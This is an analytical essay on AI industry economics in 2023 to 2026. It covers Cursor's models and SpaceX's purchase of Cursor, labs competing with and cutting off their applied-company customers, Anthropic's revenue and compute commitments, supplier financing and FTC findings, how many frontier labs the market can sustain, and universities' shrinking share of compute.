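| Model | Price of text sent | Price of text received | CursorBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15.00 | 63.9 |

On Cursor's own test, its model Composer 2 matched models that cost five to ten times as much. Cursor had made it by taking Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and training it further on programming. Cursor did not mention this until outsiders found out. A Cursor employee then said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the work of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

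In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which was still based on Kimi. Cursor said that 85% of the model's compute was used for additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Composer 2.5 matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on a newer version of CursorBench, at less than $1 a task compared with up to $11 for theirs.

An applied company can therefore replace a frontier model for part of its work if someone else gives away a good base model. Composer also has a narrow task, writing code inside a program whose developers know exactly what their customers ask for.

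Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, started in 2022 with money from OpenAI's start-up fund. In 2024 OpenAI trained a custom model for Harvey on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law, and reported that lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. By May 2025 seven general models scored higher on Harvey's test of legal work than the system Harvey had first tested on it, and the company began to offer Claude and Gemini as well as OpenAI's models. General models had similarly overtaken BloombergGPT, a model trained for finance. Harvey could keep its customers because its product was the software and legal sources around the model, and it could change the model itself.

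### How much capital an applied company needs

The table compares Cursor with OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. Annualised revenue is the May rate for Cursor and four times second-quarter revenue for the labs.

| | Cursor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | over $3 billion | over $185 billion | $141 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $4 billion | $27 billion | $46 billion |
| Revenue per dollar raised | up to $1.33 | up to $0.15 | $0.33 |

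Cursor had raised about a sixtieth as much as OpenAI but had about a seventh as much revenue. Comparing revenue with money raised understates Anthropic's efficiency, because Anthropic had spent less than $10 billion of what it had raised. Not every applied company had as much revenue per dollar raised as Cursor. When Harvey's annualised revenue passed $100 million in August 2025, it had raised about $800 million, or roughly 12 cents of revenue per dollar raised. Harvey also had some of that money left, and its investors were paying for growth they expected later.

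Anthropic and Cursor differ more clearly in what they had to buy before they could sell anything. Anthropic had to train a model and order chips more than a year ahead. Cursor's model fees grew with its sales, and it could have cut them within weeks if customers had left.

That advantage shrinks once an applied company wants its own frontier models. By January 2026 Cursor was competing with the labs for researchers, and it reportedly won over one intern with a $20 million package (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*). It also began training a much larger model from scratch on SpaceX's machines, with ten times the compute.

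### SpaceX's purchase

SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, had plenty of chips but few business customers for its Grok models. Cursor, which had such customers, lacked chips. In April SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay it $10 billion for their joint work. It decided to buy in June, two trading days after listing its own shares, and paid in SpaceX stock. Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor* reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August.

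By then the two companies had released a joint model, Grok 4.5, for coding, finance and legal work. Cursor told its users that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, had capital expenditure of $20.7 billion in 2025, more than half of it on AI, and its AI division lost $6.4 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). SpaceX therefore spent at least three times as much on AI equipment in one year as Cursor had ever raised.

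On 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. It still offers models from Anthropic and Google, as well as some open-weight models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### When a supplier sells the same product

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, while it was selling Claude to Cursor and other coding companies. 鲍 recounts that Anthropic executives had privately told Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. Techmeme's *A profile of Cursor* traces that story to a single source in Business Insider. The executives may well have meant it, since Anthropic first released Claude Code as a research preview. A year later, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor.

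A lab has a large cost advantage in this kind of competition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. At that rate, a lab would spend $1.80 to provide the model use for which the applied company in the subscription example pays $12. The lab could sell a similar product for $12 and have $10.20 left towards research, staff and marketing, while the applied company would have nothing left at that price after paying its model fees.

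Anthropic seems to have priced Claude Code aggressively. An analysis by Cursor, a competitor, found that a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025, and another source later put the maximum at $5,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. Few subscribers would reach these limits, and the figures may be at list prices. If so, at a cost of 15 cents per dollar of list price, the heaviest users would cost Anthropic about $750 a month, still far more than the $200 they pay.

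One of Cursor's investors told Fortune (2026) that several start-ups in his portfolio were moving away from Cursor. A consulting firm that paid Cursor $250,000 expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing the year before. OpenAI has its own coding agent, Codex, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have announced plans for health care.

Although Cursor was losing customers to Claude Code, its annualised revenue doubled between February and May 2026 because the market was growing so quickly. It also began to compete outside programming. In July it was building an agent to rival Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, the labs' general-purpose agents (Constantin, *Cursor Sand*, 2026).

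### Cutting off a customer

A lab can also stop selling a company access to its models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was negotiating a sale and OpenAI was the expected buyer. A year later, OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor.

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms by distilling OpenAI's models. Cursor could keep using the existing models until the deadline but would get no new ones.

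OpenAI had less power over Cursor than the announcement suggested. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Truell said that OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor. When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds the GPT-6 family. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal tightens the limits on SpaceX's use of the models' output.

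In both cases a lab acted against a customer that a rival lab had just bought or was expected to buy. Applied companies that stay independent probably run less risk of this, but their founders often hope to sell, and a rival lab may be the highest bidder.

Anthropic had its own reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, Cursor's new owner. It rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

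Companies can also lose access to a model for reasons that neither they nor the lab chose. In the summer of 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software company Avantra, said that teams prepared to lose any one model barely noticed.

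### Anthropic's largest customers

Labs also need applied companies. In mid-2025 Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that most of Anthropic's revenue came from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. OpenAI earned only about 27% of its revenue from its API and 73% from ChatGPT, according to Sacra's *Claude Code vs. Cursor*.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, or about $551 million each and $1.1 billion together. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, according to 程's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). Neither guess has been confirmed. Many of Anthropic's other large customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

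One employee claimed that Cursor's API use once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, which is harder to believe. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and 40% of that is $154 million. Cursor's own sales were running at only about $100 million a year around the time Claude Code came out. The claim might be true of a short period or of one kind of sale.

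Anthropic depended less on any single customer in 2026. In the first nine months, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together supplied about 25%. However, those five paid about $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each. A customer still paying only $551 million would have supplied less than 2% of revenue.

A large customer's threat to leave is also weaker when the supplier is short of chips. Anthropic was short of them for much of 2026, so it could have sold a departing customer's capacity to others. If the capacity of the labs' new data centres ever exceeds demand, their largest customers will be able to bargain much harder.

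### Who will earn the profits?

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic, which supplied it with models, was profitable in 2025. For part of the year Cursor probably paid Anthropic more than it collected from its own customers, yet Anthropic still had an operating loss of $8.1 billion. Investors in both companies were covering part of the cost of customers' software.

Since then, margins have moved in the labs' favour. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's gross margin at −94% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 implies a margin of about 85%. Cursor's gross margin rose from about −30% to slightly above zero. The two companies' margins are not quite comparable, because a lab must also pay for its next model out of its gross profit, but Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter suggests that the difference is real.

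The opposing argument is that models are becoming a commodity, a product that buyers can get equally well from several sellers, so competition will push their price down towards the cost of running them. Open-weight models matter even to companies that never use them. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models can set the price without winning market share. If an open model can do a job for $1, a lab can charge more only by doing it better or more conveniently. Cursor's margins improved once Composer let it do part of its work without paying a lab, which supports his argument.

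In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) accepts that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap but thinks the labs can still win, because they sell the newest level and can keep moving ahead. He adds that email and the web run on free, open standards and still support very large and concentrated industries. This comparison supports the labs' case less than he thinks, because the money in those industries went mostly to companies that built products on the standards, as applied companies build on the labs' models. A lab is in the same position only to the extent that it sells products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code.

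Amazon and Google also take a share. They handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They earn this whichever applied company wins the customer. Some businesses now avoid both Cursor and Claude Code by using free, open-source software to manage their coding agents. Constantin reports savings of up to 97%, though this is not typical. Neither the labs nor the applied companies profit from the money customers save this way.

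Surveys of business buyers provide more evidence about dependence than about profit. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives in 2026, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service. Zapier sells software that connects other companies' products, so it benefits from such worries. The poll also doesn't separate labs from applied companies. A buyer that can't do without Cursor gives the bargaining power to Cursor, whichever model Cursor uses.

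Mint's *Load up on coding* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that coding was businesses' dominant use of AI "by nearly an order of magnitude". So most of the evidence about competition between labs and applied companies comes from the market where the labs are strongest. The labs' own staff are programmers who can test a coding product every day. Coding is also easy to train for, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

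In law, medicine and finance, more of the product lies outside the model, in private records, licensed sources and checks that a regulator will accept. The Information reported in September 2026 that revenue was rising at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools to financial firms, despite the threat from a Claude product for finance. This is encouraging for applied companies, but Cursor's revenue was encouraging too, and rising sales do not show how much of the money the companies keep.

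Cursor's shareholders sold the company without waiting for it to make a profit. In April, SpaceX set the price at about 20 times Cursor's annualised revenue, close to the 22 times at which investors valued Anthropic in November. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so the shareholders' return now depends on whether the combined company can earn back what it spends on chips.

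## Who can still afford frontier research, 2023 to 2026

Companies built almost 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. A model can count as notable if, for example, it set a benchmark record or many people use it. The figure shows how far universities have fallen behind, but it groups OpenAI with companies that have 30 employees. Funding and chips better show how few organisations can work at the frontier.

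### Shares of money and chips

Crunchbase, a firm that tracks start-up funding, counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion of it, or 57%. The quarter was unusual because it included OpenAI's record round. Most of that round came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so little of it was venture capital in the ordinary sense.

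Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large labs were using in December 2025, for research and customers combined. The figures are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The last column assumes a world total of 16 million.

| Lab | Middle estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
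| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five labs together used about 38% of the world's AI compute. The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and assumes that chips are in use three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million chips were in use, and the labs' share was 51%.

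Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and specialized AI for uses such as biology, robotics and social media recommendations. A company may also own chips that it doesn't use for frontier research. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business.

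The labs' share may rise quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. If such a difference lasts,

share after t years = starting share × (labs' growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI estimates that they actually had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Starting from 15%, they would reach 63% in five years.

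Epoch AI expects the two labs to keep gaining because their revenue and fundraising let them outbid other users. It thinks the labs are the most likely cause of the rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour in early 2026. Universities and small companies rent from the same market, so the rise affects them too. Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed to 47% a quarter, which would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year.

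Labs that already use most of the world's AI chips can expand their computing power only as fast as chip production grows. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once labs reach that limit, continued fourfold growth in computing power would require this spending to more than double every year. It thinks this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy.

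### Suppliers that invest in their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, so much of the money they raise goes to cloud companies and chip makers, which also provide some of it. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets.

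Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033. It owes these sums even if it doesn't use the computing. All three companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers and develop competing models.

Seven suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares immediately after its November listing, at the price the public paid. Nvidia and Google took $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC took the rest. Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026) notes that Google's purchase was part of an investment it had already promised, so adding it to the earlier figures would double-count the money. The shares generally carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3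 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as primarily "strategic business partners".

Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, supports Anthropic mainly through guarantees and loans. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will cover part of any loss:

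Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the amount outstanding − sale price of the equipment

If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to other customers, because fewer can use them.

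Under a separate agreement, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, which sold the chips, to cover some of its lease payments. Anthropic would borrow the money by issuing Broadcom convertible notes at 9% interest or more.

### How $518 billion became $900 billion

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments differ mainly because they include different contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. A month later, Tom's Hardware added up the agreements in the public filing and got about $800 billion. The table shows both totals in billions of dollars.

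| Agreement | September draft | October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom equipment leases | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| AMD | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Nscale and Lambda, two data-centre companies | not included | 85.9 |
| More TPUs for delivery in 2028 to 2031 | not included | 125 to 150 |
| Total | 518.2 | 782 to 807 |

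Larger agreements with Google, SpaceX and Microsoft account for only $53 billion of the increase. The rest comes from Nscale, Lambda and the later TPUs.

Both totals mix firm obligations with estimates and upper limits. In the September draft, the agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which made up about 80% of the total, were non-cancellable or required payment regardless of use. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and the AMD agreement has no fixed price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the $807 billion as fixed debt.

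Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in its October filing, then put it at $895.4 billion on 2 November. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total is higher, presumably because it includes contracts that the October filing did not describe. But it leaves out the TPUs due from 2028, so adding it to the older estimates or replacing one with the other can mislead.

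Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centers. Of that, $213.8 billion depended on conditions such as financing and permits, or came with a right to cancel. The remaining commitment was about $682 billion, or ten years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

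Critics call such arrangements circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit, and it owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. On net, it has spent only $4 billion in cash. Its share price may rise because of those sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer.

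The reply is that the money pays for machines that people use, and Anthropic's accounts support this. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost $18.9 billion, so customers paid more than enough to cover the computing. Amazon and Google have also invested or promised about $76 billion, a third of the $231 billion that Anthropic must spend with them, so the rest has to come from elsewhere. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion.

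OpenAI depends more on its suppliers' money. It was making heavy losses when Amazon and Nvidia promised about two-thirds of its March 2026 funding round. Without that money OpenAI could not have ordered so much computing, so the critics are right that suppliers have increased demand for their own products. Whether this was wise depends on OpenAI's future sales, because even a data centre full of working machines can earn too little to repay the people who financed it.

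Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the growth it thinks possible. That gives the company some protection if it overestimates its own sales, but less if demand for AI falls as a whole, because other labs would be trying to get rid of machines too. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, similarly argues that the guarantees may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

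### What regulators found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

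The staff found that the agreements required the labs to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". One cloud company thought it risked little, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner failed. Another company publicly described its investment and the lab's cloud contract as separate decisions, but several companies treated the two as linked in their documents.

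The investors also gained influence and information. One agreement effectively prevented a lab from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. The labs in turn received discounts on computing, some much larger than the advertised ones. One respondent believed that only a few companies could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough machines.

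Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in its announcement that such partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and most of their evidence dates from before October 2024, when the sums were far smaller. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became chair days later, supported only part of the report, as the title of his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates.

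Ferguson nevertheless continued an investigation of Microsoft that Khan had begun. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the FTC sent formal demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors early in 2026. Most of its earlier questions to Microsoft were about software licences, but about a third were about AI and reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own research after investing in OpenAI, removing a possible competitor.

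Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether the same partnerships counted as mergers. In 2024 it decided that it had no grounds to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic further, and in March 2025 it reached the same decision about Microsoft and OpenAI. Its separate inquiry into cloud computing recommended considering special rules for Microsoft and Amazon, according to Briefly's *FTC to investigate Microsoft's cloud and AI dominance*.

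American regulators have since turned their attention to deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* says that the FTC began examining these deals in January 2026 and that no regulator had yet undone one. Meta had spent $15 billion on a deal that brought it the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

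Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference. It licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* cites values of $17 billion to $20 billion for the deal. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026).

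### How many labs can the market support?

The usual economic argument for concentration begins with fixed costs. A lab has to pay for its research whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so a lab with more customers can spread the cost more thinly. If all labs are the same size, the number that can break even is

number of labs = total revenue × share left after serving and selling ÷ research cost per lab

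If labs earn $100 billion in total, have 60% of it left over to pay for research, and must each spend $10 billion on that research, the market has room for six labs. If revenue doubled and nothing else changed, there would be room for 12. But the existing labs could use the extra revenue to double their research spending. Any competitor would then have to match them, so there would still be room for only six. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), arguing that a growing market need not attract more firms if firms can win customers by spending more on quality.

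OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. In the first half, Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. If both companies kept that share and research cost each lab $20 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent in 2025, their revenue could fund between three and four labs. Including Google's AI revenue would raise that estimate, but research has become more expensive since 2025 and competition would reduce the 66%, both of which would lower it.

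Anthropic started six years after OpenAI and overtook it in quarterly revenue in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $965 billion in little more than a year. This seems to contradict the theory, but Anthropic entered when frontier research was much cheaper. Its compute for all of 2023 cost less than one week of its compute does now.

xAI tried a faster route. Musk founded it in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had more than half as much compute as Anthropic. It had fewer business customers, though, and in 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. At full delivery Anthropic will pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $3.1 billion a month. Musk could buy his way into the group of labs with the most chips, but the chips alone did not win enough customers to keep them busy.

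Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, helped start Inflection AI in 2022, and in June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion to build general models. Nine months later he left for Microsoft with most of the staff, in a deal in which Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Investors have nevertheless continued to fund famous founders. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which had not released a product either, had raised about $3 billion by then.

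Chinese labs have stayed in business with much smaller budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only a few per cent as much as OpenAI on research compute. Their models mostly trail the best American ones by several months, but they have a home market where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell. Sutton's argument allows for companies like these, which compete on price instead of trying to have the best model. It applies much more strongly to the frontier, where every lab with a large share of the world's compute now has a very rich owner or money from its suppliers.

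### Universities lose researchers and machines

Researchers began moving from universities to companies long before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that almost 70% of new American AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Higher pay is an obvious reason for the move, but researchers who want to study the largest models also have to work where those models are built. Epoch AI notes that while recruiting for Meta's new laboratory in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay and promised the laboratory some of the industry's highest levels of compute.

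*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 university researchers at 35 institutions about their computers. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. The sample is small, and researchers who were short of machines may have been more likely to answer.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much a university could do with the chips it had. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had originally taken three days to train on 64 GPUs. They found that, with better settings for the hardware, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days. That is 1,728 GPU-hours, or about $3,500 at $2 an hour. GPT-6 Astra's training probably cost at least 100,000 times as much.

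### Public computing programmes

Governments have begun to buy computers for researchers, but on a much smaller scale than the labs. In January 2023, an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or roughly $2.6 billion every two months. The US government began a pilot of the resource in 2024 that relied partly on donations from companies, including $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft.

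Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a computer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100, so OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI at the end of 2025. The British government has promised another £1 billion to expand its public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. The European Union plans to put €20 billion towards four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would come much closer to a frontier lab's resources, but many companies and universities would have to share them.

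Switzerland has shown what a public computer can do when researchers use much of it for one model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Apertus took nearly twice the compute of DeepSeek's V3, and would cost about $10 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. A government can therefore pay for one large training run fairly easily. But Apertus did not match the best closed models of 2025, and it is much harder to pay for the years of experiments behind a frontier model and the staff to run them.

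### What universities and small labs still lead

Researchers can often test a new method on a small model, and some of the most useful methods have come from universities. Dao, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published *FlashAttention* in 2022. Their method calculates a Transformer's attention in blocks small enough to fit in a chip's fastest memory. This gives the same result with less time spent moving data, and it made training GPT-2 up to three times faster. If a frontier lab uses such a method to cut its compute by even a few per cent, it saves more money than most university departments spend.

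In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford also simplified the training that had made ChatGPT helpful. They showed how to train a language model directly on people's rankings of its answers, without the separate scoring model that OpenAI had used.

Small groups can also lead in designing tests for models. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, mainly at Princeton, built *SWE-bench* (2023) from 2,294 real software problems, and the frontier labs soon used it to advertise their coding models. Universities have an advantage here because they are not selling the models they test. But to test closed models they need the labs' permission, or at least a paid account, and they usually cannot see how the labs trained them.

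Small teams, including university groups, can also still train and publish special-purpose models that compete with those of companies, where good public data exists. MIT researchers, for example, worked on Boltz-2, an open protein model that roughly matches AlphaFold 3. Universities can use open-weight models to study how language models work inside, which requires access to their parameters but much less compute than training them.
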